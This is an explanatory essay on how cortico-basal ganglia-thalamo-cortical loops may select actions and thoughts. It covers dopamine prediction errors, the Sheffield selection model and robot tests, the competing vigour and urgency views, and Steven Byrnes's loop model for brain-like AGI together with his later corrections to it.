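# Cortico-basal ganglia-thalamo-cortical loops and the selection of thoughts in brain-like AGI safety

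## The loops between cortex, basal ganglia and thalamus

Cortico-basal ganglia-thalamo-cortical loops (CBGTC loops, or "loops" for short) are circuits that run from the cerebral cortex through the basal ganglia, a group of nuclei deep in the brain, to the thalamus and back to the cortex. Many neuroscientists hold that these loops select which few of the many possible actions an animal takes at any given moment. Steven Byrnes, whom Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience* calls "a physicist turned AI safety researcher", once used the same loops to explain how a brain settles on one thought over another. The questions here are what decides which action or thought wins, and whether the answer could help people steer an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do the full range of things that human minds do.

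Byrnes writes about brain-like AGI, a hypothetical AGI that uses principles of learning and reasoning similar to the human brain's. In *Two subsystems: Learning & Steering* (revised 2026), he divides the brain into two parts. The Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90% of the brain's volume and includes the cortex, the cerebellum and the striatum, which is the main input structure of the basal ganglia. The Steering Subsystem is mostly the hypothalamus and brainstem, and its circuitry is largely innate. It runs reflexes such as goosebumps and sends the Learning Subsystem reward signals that determine what it learns to do well. Because these signals differ between species, a squirrel's cortex gets good at burying nuts and a human's gets good at gaining social status. In a brain-like AGI, programmers would have to supply the Steering Subsystem themselves.

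The division rests on a contested claim, which Byrnes sets out in *"Learning from scratch" in the brain* (revised 2026). He thinks that the cortex, striatum and cerebellum begin life like a neural network with random weights, and that their outputs help the animal no more often than chance until learning improves them. The genome still provides the learning rules, the large-scale wiring and settings such as learning rates, so the brain is not quite a blank slate. As part of his evidence, he cites Blumberg and Adolph, who argued in 2023 that cortical control of the eyes, face, head and limbs is absent at birth. He also thinks that every part of the cortex runs roughly the same algorithm, which would make it hard to explain how the parts do such different jobs unless each learned its own. But he puts most weight on how well the assumption has helped him explain other facts about the brain,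 which will not persuade a reader who doubts those explanations. Byrnes expects strong disagreement from evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who believe that evolution built specialised modules into the mind. Studies of infants cannot easily settle the matter, since a three-month-old has already had about four million waking seconds to learn.

The anatomy of the loops does not depend on who is right about this, but the loops cross Byrnes's line between the parts of the brain that learn from scratch and the parts that don't. Since July 2024 he has placed the pallidum, the next stop after the striatum, among the parts that don't, and he regards the thalamus as only partly a learner.

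### Once round the loop

Each loop has four steps. Cortical neurons excite neurons in the striatum, making them more likely to fire. The striatal neurons inhibit the output nuclei of the basal ganglia, which are the internal globus pallidus and the substantia nigra pars reticulata. These nuclei inhibit the thalamus, and the thalamus excites the cortex, completing the loop.

The two inhibitory steps matter because the output nuclei fire constantly, typically at about 30 spikes a second in rodents and 60 in primates (Humphries 2025, *The Computational Bottleneck of Basal Ganglia Output*). On the standard view, this keeps their targets in the thalamus under constant inhibition. When the cortex excites one patch of striatum, that patch inhibits some of the output neurons, their firing drops, and the thalamic neurons they were inhibiting become free to respond. Neuroscientists call this disinhibition,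 and it permits activity without causing it. The *Basal ganglia* chapter of the online textbook Computational Cognitive Neuroscience compares it to a green traffic light, which lets waiting cars go but does nothing on an empty road.

The route just described is the direct pathway. A second population of striatal neurons, mixed in among the first, starts the indirect pathway. These neurons inhibit the external globus pallidus, which itself inhibits the output nuclei, so when they fire, the output nuclei become more active and the thalamus less active. Some of this influence passes through the subthalamic nucleus, a small lens-shaped structure whose neurons, unlike those of its neighbours, excite their targets. The cortex also excites the subthalamic nucleus without going through the striatum, which is called the hyperdirect pathway. A pathway with an even number of inhibitory steps between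 cortex and thalamus releases the thalamus, and one with an odd number suppresses it.

| Pathway | Route (+ excites, − inhibits) | Inhibitory steps | Effect on thalamus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | cortex + striatum − output nuclei − thalamus | 2 | released |
| Indirect, short form | cortex + striatum − external pallidum − output nuclei − thalamus | 3 | suppressed |
| Indirect, through the subthalamic nucleus | cortex + striatum − external pallidum − subthalamic nucleus + output nuclei − thalamus | 3 | suppressed |
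| Hyperdirect | cortex + subthalamic nucleus + output nuclei − thalamus | 1 | suppressed |

Some cortical axons also take more direct routes. *The mouse cortico–basal ganglia–thalamic network* (Foster, Barry and colleagues, 2021) reports some that run straight to the substantia nigra pars reticulata, in the part of the mouse brain that deals with the mouth and forelimbs. *Convergence of inputs from the basal ganglia with layer 5* (2024) traced others in mice from the motor cortex directly to the thalamic neurons at the end of the loop, bypassing the basal ganglia. A single cortical neuron might therefore excite a thalamic neuron directly and also disinhibit it through the basal ganglia, but nobody has yet tested whether any does.

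### Dopamine as a training signal

Which cortical activity excites which striatal neuron changes with experience, and dopamine has a large part in the change. The neurons that release it sit in the midbrain and send their axons to the striatum more heavily than anywhere else. In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz recorded from such neurons in monkeys that were receiving drops of juice. With Peter Dayan and Read Montague he then matched the recordings to a quantity from reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent can learn from rewards. The quantity is the reward prediction error:

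δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward that arrives, V(now) is the future reward the animal was expecting, V(next) is what it expects a moment later, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. A positive δ means things turned out better than expected.

The formula fits Schultz's three results. For simplicity, let a drop of juice be worth 1 and let γ be 1. An untrained monkey expects nothing, so a drop of juice gives an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and the dopamine neurons fired in a burst. After many trials in which a signal came before the juice, the burst moved to the signal, where expectation now jumped from 0 to 1. The juice itself was fully expected, so its error was 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. When the signal came but the juice did not, the error was 0 + 0 − 1 = −1, and firing dipped below its usual level when the juice was due.

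Later experiments support the core of this theory. Frank (2025), in *Adaptive Cost-Benefit Control Fueled by Striatal Dopamine*, reviews findings that larger positive errors go with larger dopamine bursts and larger negative errors with longer pauses, and that animals learn as the theory predicts when experimenters produce these signals artificially. Bursts strengthen the cortical inputs to active neurons of the direct pathway, which carry D1 dopamine receptors. Dips strengthen the inputs to active neurons of the indirect pathway, which carry D2 receptors. When a movement turns out better than expected, the animal therefore becomes more likely to repeat it.

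Dopamine signals have turned out to be more varied than one number broadcast to the whole brain, though. Some mark surprising events that involve no reward. In the amygdala, the prefrontal cortex and part of the ventral striatum, dopamine seems to track surprise whether the news is good or bad. Dopamine also rises slowly as an animal nears a goal, and Frank links these ramps more to current motivation than to learning. He still thinks that signals that rise for good news and fall for bad predominate across most of the striatum, and he collects extensive evidence for this. Prediction error still describes the main signal there, but it is a poor description of everything dopamine does.

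### From one funnel to many circuits

In the 1970s neuroscientists mostly pictured the basal ganglia as a funnel that mixed inputs from the whole cortex and sent the result through the thalamus to the motor cortex. On this view, the system's main job was to turn the activity of other areas into movement. By 1981 DeLong and Georgopoulos had proposed two separate loops, one for movement and one for the association areas. Alexander, DeLong and Strick (1986), in *Parallel Organization of Functionally Segregated Circuits Linking Basal Ganglia and Cortex*, proposed at least five parallel circuits, each centred on its own part of the frontal lobe. They named these the motor, oculomotor, dorsolateral prefrontal, lateral orbitofrontal and anterior cingulate circuits.

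Only the first two loops are obviously concerned with moving the body or eyes. Haber (2003), in *The primate basal ganglia*, associates the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex with working memory and planning, the orbital cortex with learning from rewards, and the medial prefrontal cortex, which includes the anterior cingulate, with emotion. Any account of the loops' role in thinking has to start from those three.

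Each of the five circuits is partly open and partly closed. In the monkey motor circuit, four cortical areas send overlapping axons to the putamen, one of the two large parts of the striatum: the supplementary motor area, the arcuate premotor area, the motor cortex and the somatosensory cortex, which handles touch and body position. Signals then pass through the internal globus pallidus to one region of the thalamus, which sends them back only to the supplementary motor area. The circuit is closed for that area because it both sends input and receives output, and open for the other three because they only send input. Each circuit therefore still acts as a funnel, but it combines input only from areas with related functions.

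Alexander and colleagues acknowledged that they had mostly pieced the circuits together from stretches traced by different laboratories, and that they often had to assume that two anatomists used the same name for the same patch of tissue. The data were sparsest between the output nuclei and the thalamus, where the circuits lie closest together. They also suggested that neurons at matching stages probably perform similar operations, since the wiring looks much the same from one circuit to the next. Extending a theory of movement to thought, as Byrnes does, depends on that guess, which in 1986 was an inference from anatomy that nobody had tested by comparing the circuits in operation.

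### How separate are the circuits?

Critics soon objected that if the five circuits were completely separate, motives could not shape plans, and plans could not shape movements. Joel and Weiner argued in 1994 that the circuits are open and interconnected. According to Haber, they proposed in a 1997 paper that the subthalamic nucleus, through its connections to both segments of the globus pallidus, could allow regions concerned with cognition to influence those concerned with emotion and movement.

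Haber's own proposal is that the circuits interact through the dopamine neurons. Every region of the striatum sends axons to the midbrain and receives dopamine axons back, but the neurons it reaches are not exactly the ones that project back to it. The ventral striatum, which gets its cortical input from areas for emotion and reward, reaches the dopamine neurons that project back to it and also some that project to the central striatum. The central striatum reaches neurons that project to the dorsolateral striatum, the motor region. The connections therefore form a spiral that leads from motivation through cognition to movement. The spiral runs mostly one way, because the ventral striatum influences a wide range of dopamine neurons and receives input from few, while the dorsolateral striatum influences few and receives input from a wide range. Haber also describes a second crossing point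 in the thalamus, where cortical areas send axons into regions that belong to other circuits. The anatomy shows where one circuit could influence another, but it cannot show how much this happens in a behaving animal.

The evidence for these loops remained patched together for thirty-five years. According to Foster and colleagues, nobody had demonstrated a whole loop within a single animal by any method before they did it in mice. They injected pairs of tracers, one that travels forward along axons and one that travels backward, into two non-adjacent stations of a loop, and the labels met at the two stations they had not injected. To check that a signal returns to its starting point, they used light to stimulate thalamic axons while recording from cortical neurons that project to the striatum. Nine of the thirteen neurons responded, all with excitation. When they injected two neighbouring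 loops, the labels appeared in neighbouring but separate places.

Foster and colleagues started from 29 divisions of the striatum, based on cortical input, and ended with six parallel subnetworks. They found considerable mixing downstream of the striatum. A small patch of the substantia nigra pars reticulata received axons from 6.5 striatal divisions on average, against 3.75 for a patch of the same size in the external globus pallidus, so the direct pathway pools its inputs more than the indirect one does. The finer counts call for some caution, because the data for the front half of the substantia nigra fitted six divisions as well as ten. The team chose ten because it wanted the finest coherent map. The map also omits the internal globus pallidus, which is one of the two output nuclei, and the subthalamic nucleus, which relays the hyperdirect pathway.

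Later work has added detail and at least one exception. *Segregated basal ganglia output pathways correspond to genetically divergent neuronal subclasses* (2024) summarises how different parts of the output nuclei project to distinct targets in the thalamus, midbrain and hindbrain, so much of the output goes down towards the body and never returns to the cortex. The exception is the auditory circuit, which *The External Globus Pallidus as the Hub* (2024) traced in mice from the cortex through the tail of the striatum to the external globus pallidus, and from there both to the auditory thalamus and directly to the cortex. This circuit bypasses the usual output nuclei, so it falls outside the standard definition of a CBGTC loop, although its route through the thalamus also has two inhibitory steps.

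The circuits contain both closed loops and cross-links, so they are partly segregated and partly interconnected, rather than one or the other as the older debate assumed. Researchers still disagree about how much each type of connection contributes.

### The narrow part of the loop

The number of neurons falls steeply between the striatum and the output nuclei. Humphries reports that in rats, the striatum of one hemisphere has about 2.8 million neurons and the output nuclei have about 30,000 in total, a ratio of roughly 93 to 1. Human figures come from *Stereological study of the neuronal number and volume of 38 brain subdivisions*, a post-mortem comparison of people with and without autism. In people without autism, the putamen and the caudate nucleus, the two large parts of the striatum, together averaged 114 million neurons per hemisphere. The internal globus pallidus had about 408,000,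 a ratio of about 280 to 1. That is too high for the output nuclei as a whole because it omits the substantia nigra pars reticulata. Adding every neuron in the substantia nigra, including dopamine neurons, lowers the ratio to about 103 to 1, and the true figure lies between these two.

These ratios also count striatal neurons of both pathways, although only those of the direct pathway act on the output nuclei without a relay. For mice, Humphries assumes that half of the striatum's projection neurons belong to the direct pathway, which gives about 16 direct-pathway neurons for each neuron in the substantia nigra pars reticulata. The numbers grow again beyond this bottleneck, where he estimates between 13 and 154 target neurons for each of these output neurons. The signal that passes through the bottleneck must be far coarser than the cortical activity that triggered it.

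Humphries thinks that disinhibition makes the problem worse. If all an output neuron can do is stop firing, it carries one bit, on or off. Yet in many tasks output neurons also raise their firing, and some of these rises are as tightly timed to the animal's movements as the drops are. He therefore proposes that the output works as a set of adjustable weights:

D**a** = **f**

In this equation **a** lists the firing rates of the output neurons, D holds the strengths of their connections to each target, and **f** is the resulting pattern of inhibition across a much larger number of targets. Each neuron's firing rate scales a fixed pattern of inhibition, and the patterns add up, so increases in firing matter as much as decreases. A hundred neurons that can go up, go down or stay level have 3¹⁰⁰ joint settings, more than 5 × 10⁴⁷, compared with 2¹⁰⁰ for neurons that are only on or off. The model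 also implies that steady firing at rest inhibits some targets more than others, whereas many theories assume it inhibits them all equally. Experimenters had recorded increases in firing before Humphries proposed the model, so those recordings motivate it more than they test it. The recordings do show that release from inhibition is only part of what the output nuclei do to the thalamus.

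## How the basal ganglia could select an action

Redgrave, Prescott and Gurney (1999), in *The Basal Ganglia*, proposed that these circuits evolved to solve the selection problem, which arises whenever two or more systems compete for the same limited resource. Their example is a simple animal that can feed, drink or flee, but only one at a time. Different parts of its brain can prepare all three actions in parallel, but they share one set of muscles, so something has to select which part controls the muscles.

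In Redgrave and colleagues' account, selection depends on salience, a single number for how strongly an action competes for control. The salience of feeding might rise when food is in view or energy reserves are low, and fall as the animal fills up. Evolution and learning both adjust the weights given to these signals, so a faint sign of a predator can outrank strong hunger. Because salience puts all actions on the same scale, a selector can compare feeding with fleeing without any information about what either involves. Redgrave and colleagues suggested that the pattern of firing in one group of cortical neurons could specify an action, and the total amount of firing in the same group could give its salience.

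Besides finding the action with the strongest support, a good selector should switch cleanly, so that an action with a slight edge wins quickly and completely. It should also prevent distortion, which happens when losing actions interfere with the winner's movements. Finally, it should prevent dithering, in which an animal eats one mouthful, becomes slightly less hungry, switches to drinking, and then returns to eating after one sip. A circuit can prevent this by feeding extra support back to the action already under way, which makes that action persist.

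A brain could select an action without a central selector. If each competitor inhibits every other, the strongest will suppress the rest. But n competitors then need n(n − 1) links, whereas a central selector needs only one link to and one from each competitor, or 2n in total. Ten competitors would need 90 links without a central selector and 20 with one. Adding an eleventh would take 20 more links in the first design and 2 more in the second. This is a reason to expect a central selector where the competitors lie far apart in the brain and links take up a lot of space and energy, but it doesn't show that the basal ganglia are that selector.

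Redgrave and colleagues included "cognitive resources" among the things that systems compete for, although they drew their evidence mainly from movement. They also thought that much selection happens in parts of the brain outside the basal ganglia, without any central device.

### The Sheffield model

Gurney, Prescott and Redgrave then built a mathematical model of the circuit in *A computational model of action selection in the basal ganglia* (2001). The model gives each possible action its own channel, a matching group of neurons in every nucleus. The cortex sends each action's salience to the striatum and the subthalamic nucleus. The striatum inhibits only the output neurons in the same channel, while the subthalamic nucleus excites the output neurons in all channels. An action goes ahead when the inhibition of its output neurons outweighs the excitation from the subthalamic nucleus.

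A simplified formula illustrates the idea (it is not the model itself):

output inhibition = max(0, w × sum of all saliences − own salience)

Let w be 0.5 and let three actions have saliences of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1. The saliences add up to 1.1, so the general excitation is 0.55. The first action's output inhibition is 0, because 0.55 − 0.6 is negative. The second gets 0.55 − 0.4 = 0.15 and the third gets 0.55 − 0.1 = 0.45, so only the first can proceed.

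The formula fails when more actions compete. Adding a fourth action with a salience of 0.4 raises the general excitation to 0.75, which leaves even the strongest action with an inhibition of 0.15, so no action is selected. The real model deals with this through the external globus pallidus. Its equations are given below in the form used by Prescott, Montes González and colleagues (2006) in *A Robot Model of the Basal Ganglia*. Each unit's activity *a* moves towards its net input *u* at a rate k, so that da/dt = −k(a − u), and the table gives the values at which the units settle. Here cᵢ is the cortical input to channel i, L( ) limits a value to between 0 and 1, Σ sums over all the channels, and λ is the level of dopamine.

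| Nucleus | Activity in channel i | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Striatum, D1 neurons | D1ᵢ = L((1 + λ)cᵢ − 0.2) | inhibits the output neurons of channel i |
| Striatum, D2 neurons | D2ᵢ = L((1 − λ)cᵢ − 0.2) | inhibits the external pallidum in channel i |
| Subthalamic nucleus | STNᵢ = L(cᵢ − GPeᵢ + 0.25) | excites the external pallidum and output nuclei in all channels |
| External globus pallidus | GPeᵢ = L(0.9 ΣSTN − D2ᵢ + 0.2) | inhibits the subthalamic nucleus and output neurons in channel i |
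| Output nuclei | Oᵢ = L(0.9 ΣSTN − D1ᵢ − 0.3 GPeᵢ + 0.2) | inhibit the targets of channel i |

The −0.2 in the first two rows keeps the striatum from responding to weak inputs, just as real striatal neurons stay silent until many inputs arrive together. The positive constants keep the other nuclei active at rest, when the output settles at about 0.17.

With the same three saliences as the cortical inputs and λ at 0.2, the output for the first action falls to 0.04, while the outputs for the others rise to 0.23 and 0.48. Adding the fourth competitor now raises the first action's output only to 0.06. This is because the subthalamic nucleus excites the external pallidum, which inhibits the subthalamic nucleus, so the harder the competitors drive the subthalamic nucleus, the more the external pallidum inhibits it. Humphries and Gurney (2021), in *Making decisions in the dark basement of the brain*,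 call this capacity scaling and count it among the model's main contributions. When Gurney, Prescott and Redgrave (1998), in *The Basal Ganglia viewed as an Action Selection Device*, removed the link from the external pallidum to the subthalamic nucleus in an early simulation, the model no longer released the winning actions from inhibition properly.

In these equations, λ is the steady background level of dopamine, which is separate from the brief bursts and dips that train the loops. Dopamine strengthens the response of D1 neurons and weakens that of D2 neurons. If λ drops to 0 in the three-action example, the first action's output is 0.24, which is above its resting level, so no action goes ahead. If λ rises to 0.5, the outputs for the first two actions fall to 0 and 0.01, and both actions go ahead together. The case where λ is 0 resembles Parkinson's disease, in which patients lose dopamine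 and have trouble starting movements.

Later versions added the thalamus and its connections back to the cortex. Once the output nuclei release a channel, the thalamus excites the cortex, which increases the input to that channel and makes the selection persist. Other parts of the model are outdated. For example, the 2001 version treats the external pallidum as one population of neurons, but neuroscientists now divide it into at least two with different connections. Humphries and Gurney accept that the model was flawed from the start, but defend it as useful.

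### A robot and a lamprey

Prescott and colleagues tested the model by having it control a wheeled robot, 6 cm across, in a walled arena 55 cm square. The setup imitated a hungry rat in an unfamiliar box, with small cylinders for food and lit corners for a nest. The robot had five behaviours: looking for a cylinder, picking one up, looking for a wall, following a wall, and putting a cylinder down. Its simulated hunger grew until it delivered a cylinder, and its simulated fear faded with time.

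Each behaviour's salience was a weighted sum of what the robot sensed and its two drives, hunger and fear. For a robot with hunger at 1, fear at 0 and nothing in its gripper, looking for a cylinder has a salience of 0.69 and picking one up has a salience of 0.37. When the sensors detect a cylinder, the salience of looking falls to 0.45 and that of picking up rises to 0.79, so the robot should start to pick it up.

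Over five trials of five minutes each, the robot went through about 10,000 competitions, one for each step of its control program. In 84.4% of them, the model released one behaviour fully and held back the others. In 9.7% it released behaviours only partly, and in 5.9% it released none. It never released a second behaviour while one was fully released. In about a tenth of the competitions, the current behaviour continued even though another had a higher salience, showing the persistence that the theory requires. The robot usually collected cylinders and carried them to the nest in a sensible order.

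The robot completed no deliveries in five trials when Prescott and colleagues added 0.4 to every salience. It kept approaching a cylinder, backing away to make room for its arm and then driving forward again without picking anything up. They compare this to the behaviour of animals in conflict. In *Simulated Dopamine Modulation of a Neurorobotic Model of the Basal Ganglia* (2024), they report similar breakdowns when they changed the level of dopamine. Low dopamine slowed the robot or stopped it from moving, and high dopamine mixed parts of losing behaviours into the winning one.

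The test shows that a circuit wired like the basal ganglia can select actions. It is weaker evidence that the basal ganglia do so, because the team tuned the salience weights by hand until the robot behaved well. They also gave three behaviours an extra signal that kept their salience high until each was finished. A different selector might have done well with the same help.

Evidence that the circuit is old comes from lampreys, jawless fish whose ancestors split from those of other vertebrates about 560 million years ago. *The evolutionary origin of the vertebrate basal ganglia* (Grillner, Robertson and Stephenson-Jones, 2013) reviews work showing that lampreys have the same nuclei as mammals, with the same two types of striatal neuron and the same constantly firing output. The paper suggests that evolution added new behaviours by copying the circuit, so mammals have more copies of much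 the same design.

A circuit that has lasted this long probably does something important, but we can't tell what from its age. Grillner and colleagues say that nobody yet understands how one behaviour gets priority over another. Their evidence also concerns the circuit's output to the brainstem. When they wrote, nobody had looked for the lamprey's version of the route through the thalamus to the cortex, so the full CBGTC loop may be younger than the rest of the circuit.

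### Does the cortex choose first?

Alexander and colleagues noted in 1986 that when a stimulus triggers a movement, neurons in the basal ganglia tend to fire after those in the motor cortex. The basal ganglia could still select the action despite firing later. In the theory of Redgrave and colleagues, the cortex prepares a command and sends a copy to the basal ganglia, which then unblock it, so the cortex should fire first. But the same order also fits a rival hypothesis from Atsushi Nambu, summarised in *Computational models of basal-ganglia pathway functions*, in which the cortex has already picked the response and the direct pathway only determines when it starts.

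Other researchers have taken Nambu's argument further. Robert Turner and Michel Desmurget argued in 2010 that the basal ganglia mainly control vigour, meaning how fast and forcefully an animal moves. David Thura and Paul Cisek argued in 2017 that they control the urgency of a decision while the cortex makes the choice. *Clinical severity in Parkinson's disease is determined by decline in cortical compensation* explains that, on this view, sensory and motor areas of the cortex gather evidence for each option until the evidence for one reaches a threshold. The basal ganglia supply an urgency signal that affects how soon this happens. Parkinson's disease weakens the signal, so the cortex needs more evidence before it acts, and patients are slow to start moving.

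Desmurget and Turner trained monkeys to make sequences of joystick movements and then injected muscimol, a drug that silences neurons, into the motor part of the internal globus pallidus. *Exploring the cognitive and motor functions of the basal ganglia* reports that the monkeys moved less well but still knew the sequence. This suggests that the basal ganglia weren't choosing each movement, since the order should then have suffered too.

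Defenders of selection can fairly reply that the monkeys had practised the sequence so thoroughly that the cortex could produce it alone, and that Redgrave and colleagues never claimed the basal ganglia do all the selecting. But if defenders allow selection to happen elsewhere whenever the basal ganglia turn out not to matter, they need to specify in advance when the basal ganglia should matter.

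Newer evidence also suggests that the basal ganglia can affect choices themselves. In *Role of the primate ventral striatum as a neural hub* (2026), researchers stimulated 56 sites in the ventral striatum of two monkeys while the monkeys decided whether to choose an object. Stimulating some sites made them more likely to choose it, and stimulating others made them less likely to, with the clearest effects for objects of middling value. A signal that only made the monkeys faster or more forceful would not obviously change their choices in this way. But the stimulation may have changed how good the object seemed, while the action was chosen somewhere else.

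Selection and vigour are also less opposed than they sound, because the same output signal could determine both which action happens and how vigorously. In the Sheffield robot, behaviours that the model only partly released were slower. The vigour view has its own difficulties. Liu, Melani and colleagues (2025), in *Subsecond dopamine fluctuations do not specify the vigor of ongoing actions*, found that rapid changes in dopamine in the mouse striatum were neither necessary nor sufficient to set the vigour of a forelimb movement already in progress. This rules out one simple account of how vigour works, but slower changes in dopamine could still play a role.

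### Two pathways active at once

In the classic account, the direct and indirect pathways oppose each other, so one should be active when the other is quiet. Cui and colleagues (2013) recorded from both types of striatal neuron in mice and found that they were active together. According to *The functional logic of corticostriatal connections*, this joint activity typically began up to half a second before the animal moved.

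The most common reply is that the direct pathway promotes the chosen action while the indirect pathway suppresses its rivals. *Asymmetric cortical projections to striatal direct and indirect pathways distinctly control actions* (2025) describes this as the more recent type of model, and adds that the two pathways diverge once an animal is carrying out a sequence of actions. *The functional logic of corticostriatal connections* instead argues that because single cortical axon terminals contact both types of neuron, both should respond to the same action, with the balance between them depending on the evidence for and against it. Both types already respond to the same action in the Sheffield model. In the three-action example, with λ at 0.2, the winner's D1 neurons settle at 0.52 and its D2 neurons at 0.28.

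Joint activity is therefore stronger evidence against the simple classic account than against selection. But the role of the indirect pathway is still unsettled. *Multiple dynamic interactions from basal ganglia direct and indirect pathways* (2023) recorded and manipulated both pathways in mice trained to make a choice. The direct pathway's influence on the choice was roughly linear, while the indirect pathway's followed an inverted U. Neither the classic account nor the suppression of rival actions could explain this pattern alone. The researchers proposed a model in which the indirect pathway has two roles, one of which depends on context.

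The role of the subthalamic nucleus is also disputed. In the Sheffield model it holds actions back, but *Beyond the Brake* (2025) concludes from work in monkeys that it mostly promotes them. Activity in the nucleus during movement would not by itself refute the model, because the robot's simulated subthalamic nucleus was also 2.7 times as active during clean selection as when nothing was selected. Evidence that the nucleus helps cause the chosen movement would be harder to reconcile with the model.

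### Selecting movements or shaping them

Choosing to reach for food is different from controlling the path of the hand. Dhawale and colleagues argued in 2021 that the basal ganglia control the detailed form of learned movements. *Circuits for State-Dependent Modulation of Locomotion* similarly reports that animals need the motor cortex to learn certain timed skills, but that once they have learned them, the details of the movement depend on the dorsolateral striatum instead. If the basal ganglia only picked between finished commands, we would not expect them to control these details.

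One reply is that the basal ganglia do select, but they select parts of an action, such as pieces of a reach, rather than whole actions. Falasconi, Kanodia and Arber (2025), in *Dynamic basal ganglia output signals license and suppress forelimb movements*, recorded from 646 neurons in the substantia nigra pars reticulata of 17 mice reaching for food pellets. Of these neurons, 72% fired less during at least one part of the task and 88% fired more during at least one, so many did both. For example, a neuron might pause while the mouse reached out and fire faster while the mouse handled the food. The pattern repeated when a mouse reached twice in quick succession, and the pauses during a reach lasted longer when the reach did. By manipulating these neurons while recording from their targets in the brainstem, the team found that pauses released movements and increases in firing suppressed them.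 This fits Humphries's view that increases matter as much as drops.

In *Basal ganglia output dynamically controls skilled forelimb kinematics in real time*, Ruan and Yin (2026) reject the idea of a gate. In mice reaching for water, the total activity of the same nucleus rose during the reach. Silencing it with light made the mice reach less often and more slowly, and silencing it for just 12.5 milliseconds could stop a reach midway. Stimulating it made them reach faster.

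Some of this fits the Sheffield model better than Ruan and Yin suggest. In the three-action example, average output rises from 0.17 to 0.25 when an action wins, because the increases for the losers outweigh the drop for the winner. Silencing all the output neurons together would also release many commands at once, and these might spoil the reach. Redgrave and colleagues cite older experiments in which rats with a silenced substantia nigra could not resist turning towards and biting anything that touched their whiskers. The model does not explain the faster reaches, however, since more output should inhibit every command more strongly. Ruan and Yin acknowledge that stimulation impaired reaching in another recent study, so the result needs repeating before it can settle the issue. Both new experiments also involved a single practised movement, whereas Redgrave and colleagues started from choices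 between very different actions, such as eating and running away.

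## From selecting actions to selecting thoughts

If the loops through areas for planning, reward and emotion do the same job as the motor loop, they must select something other than movements. In 2006, Randall O'Reilly and Michael Frank proposed that the basal ganglia control what enters working memory, the small store of information that a person can keep in mind and use.

Working memory has to protect its contents from distraction but replace them quickly when something important arrives. O'Reilly and Frank's model does both with gates. Groups of neurons in the prefrontal cortex hold items by continuing to fire, and each group has its own loop through the basal ganglia. While the output nuclei inhibit the thalamus, the gate is closed and the group keeps its item. When direct-pathway neurons disinhibit the thalamus, the gate opens and the group takes in a new item. Dopamine trains the striatum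 to open the gate for items that later help earn a reward.

O'Reilly and Frank trained the model on a stream of digits and letters. After a 1, the target is an A followed by an X, and after a 2 it is a B followed by a Y. In the stream 1, B, A, X, the 1 has to stay in memory throughout, while the A replaces the B. A single gate for the whole prefrontal cortex would fail because letting in the A would erase the 1. Separate loops let the model keep one item while it replaces another.

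In 2008, Fiona McNab and Torkel Klingberg used brain imaging to test a related idea in people. A cue told participants whether they would need to ignore some of the items in the next display. When they did, activity in the prefrontal cortex and basal ganglia rose before the display appeared. People with more of this activity, especially in the globus pallidus, stored fewer irrelevant items and tended to have larger working memories. These are correlations, so they cannot show that the basal ganglia did the filtering. McNab and Klingberg also measured storage in the parietal cortex, whereas O'Reilly and Frank's gates control access to the prefrontal cortex. The result therefore supports the general idea that the basal ganglia help control access to memory more strongly than it supports the particular circuit O'Reilly and Frank proposed.

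Another reason for caution in extending findings about movement to thought is that the basal ganglia can drive movements through their connections down to the brainstem, without the neocortex. *Computational Cognitive Neuroscience* describes animals that still made remarkably precise movements after losing their entire neocortex. If thoughts are patterns of activity in the cortex, the basal ganglia would have to select them through the half of the loop that returns to the cortex, and much of the evidence about movement does not test that half.

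### Byrnes's loop model of 2021

Byrnes extended selection from single items to whole thoughts in *Big picture of phasic dopamine* (2021), a blog post in which he told readers to expect errors. In his model, the cortex proposes one or more thoughts or actions, and the striatum estimates how valuable each would be in the current context. The pallidum then amplifies the better proposals and suppresses the worse ones. The result returns through the thalamus to the cortex, where an amplified proposal is more likely to reach awareness.

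Dopamine trains the loop in two places. Suppose you walk past an alley and remember that it has a new ice cream shop. This welcome thought triggers a burst of dopamine. In the cortex, the burst strengthens the link between the alley and the shop, so the shop comes to mind more easily next time. In the striatum, it strengthens the connections that respond to the thought of the shop, so the loop amplifies that thought more when it comes up again. Byrnes admitted that the two effects were somewhat redundant and guessed that learning works better with both.

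Context matters because singing is a good idea in the shower but not in a library. Byrnes used the example of zebra finches, which Fee and Goldberg discussed in 2011. One area of the finch's brain signals how far the song has progressed, and another represents the sounds the bird can make. Both send signals to the striatum, which can therefore learn that a sound works well at one point in the song and badly at another. Fee and Goldberg used this to explain why the loop narrows so sharply after the striatum. Evaluating every sound at every moment takes many neurons, but sending the result onward takes only one channel per sound.

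Byrnes told a reader that one thought combines many loops at once. Fifty loops that could each be on or off would allow more than a quadrillion combinations. The reader had objected that if each plan has its own loop, the brain would need as many loops as it has possible plans. Byrnes agreed that this could not work, because almost every thought is new. For example, nobody has put on this jacket while humming this song and thinking about this party.

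When a thought combines several loops and turns out well, however, one burst of dopamine cannot indicate which loops deserve the credit. Byrnes expected the errors to average out slowly over time, and he suggested that the brain speeds up this process by sending some loops their own signals. His best evidence again comes from the finches. Fewer than 15% of the dopamine neurons in one part of the bird's midbrain project to the song system, and those were the ones that carried signals about mistakes in singing. This shows separate training for a motor skill, but nobody has shown it for the parts of a thought.

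The loops of the inferotemporal cortex also seemed to have nothing to select, because this area recognises objects and there is only one right answer to what an object is. Byrnes suggested in the post that these loops choose which object to attend to, such as a lion half hidden in the grass. This is consistent with the idea that every loop selects something, but it also shows how easily that idea can be adjusted to fit a new case.

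### What Byrnes withdrew

In January 2023 Byrnes added a notice to the post saying that it had "important errors". He still thought the general picture was largely right, and said most of his changes concerned how the brain's anatomy carries it out. In the comments, he wrote that practically everything he had said about neuroanatomy was at least partly wrong and called the loop diagrams "pretty bad". A reader asked how the globus pallidus could amplify anything when its neurons inhibit their targets. Byrnes answered that a signal can have an excitatory effect through inhibitory connections, as in disinhibition, but he did not defend the diagram.

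His series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022) originally included a passage on the loops and dopamine. He deleted it in July 2024 as "mostly wrong, and unnecessary for the series anyway", without listing the errors. Comparing his accounts does show one large change. In 2021 his working assumption was that the pallidum learns from scratch, like the cortex and striatum. He later moved the pallidum to the Steering Subsystem, which put the stage that amplified good proposals on the other side of the main dividing line in his theory.

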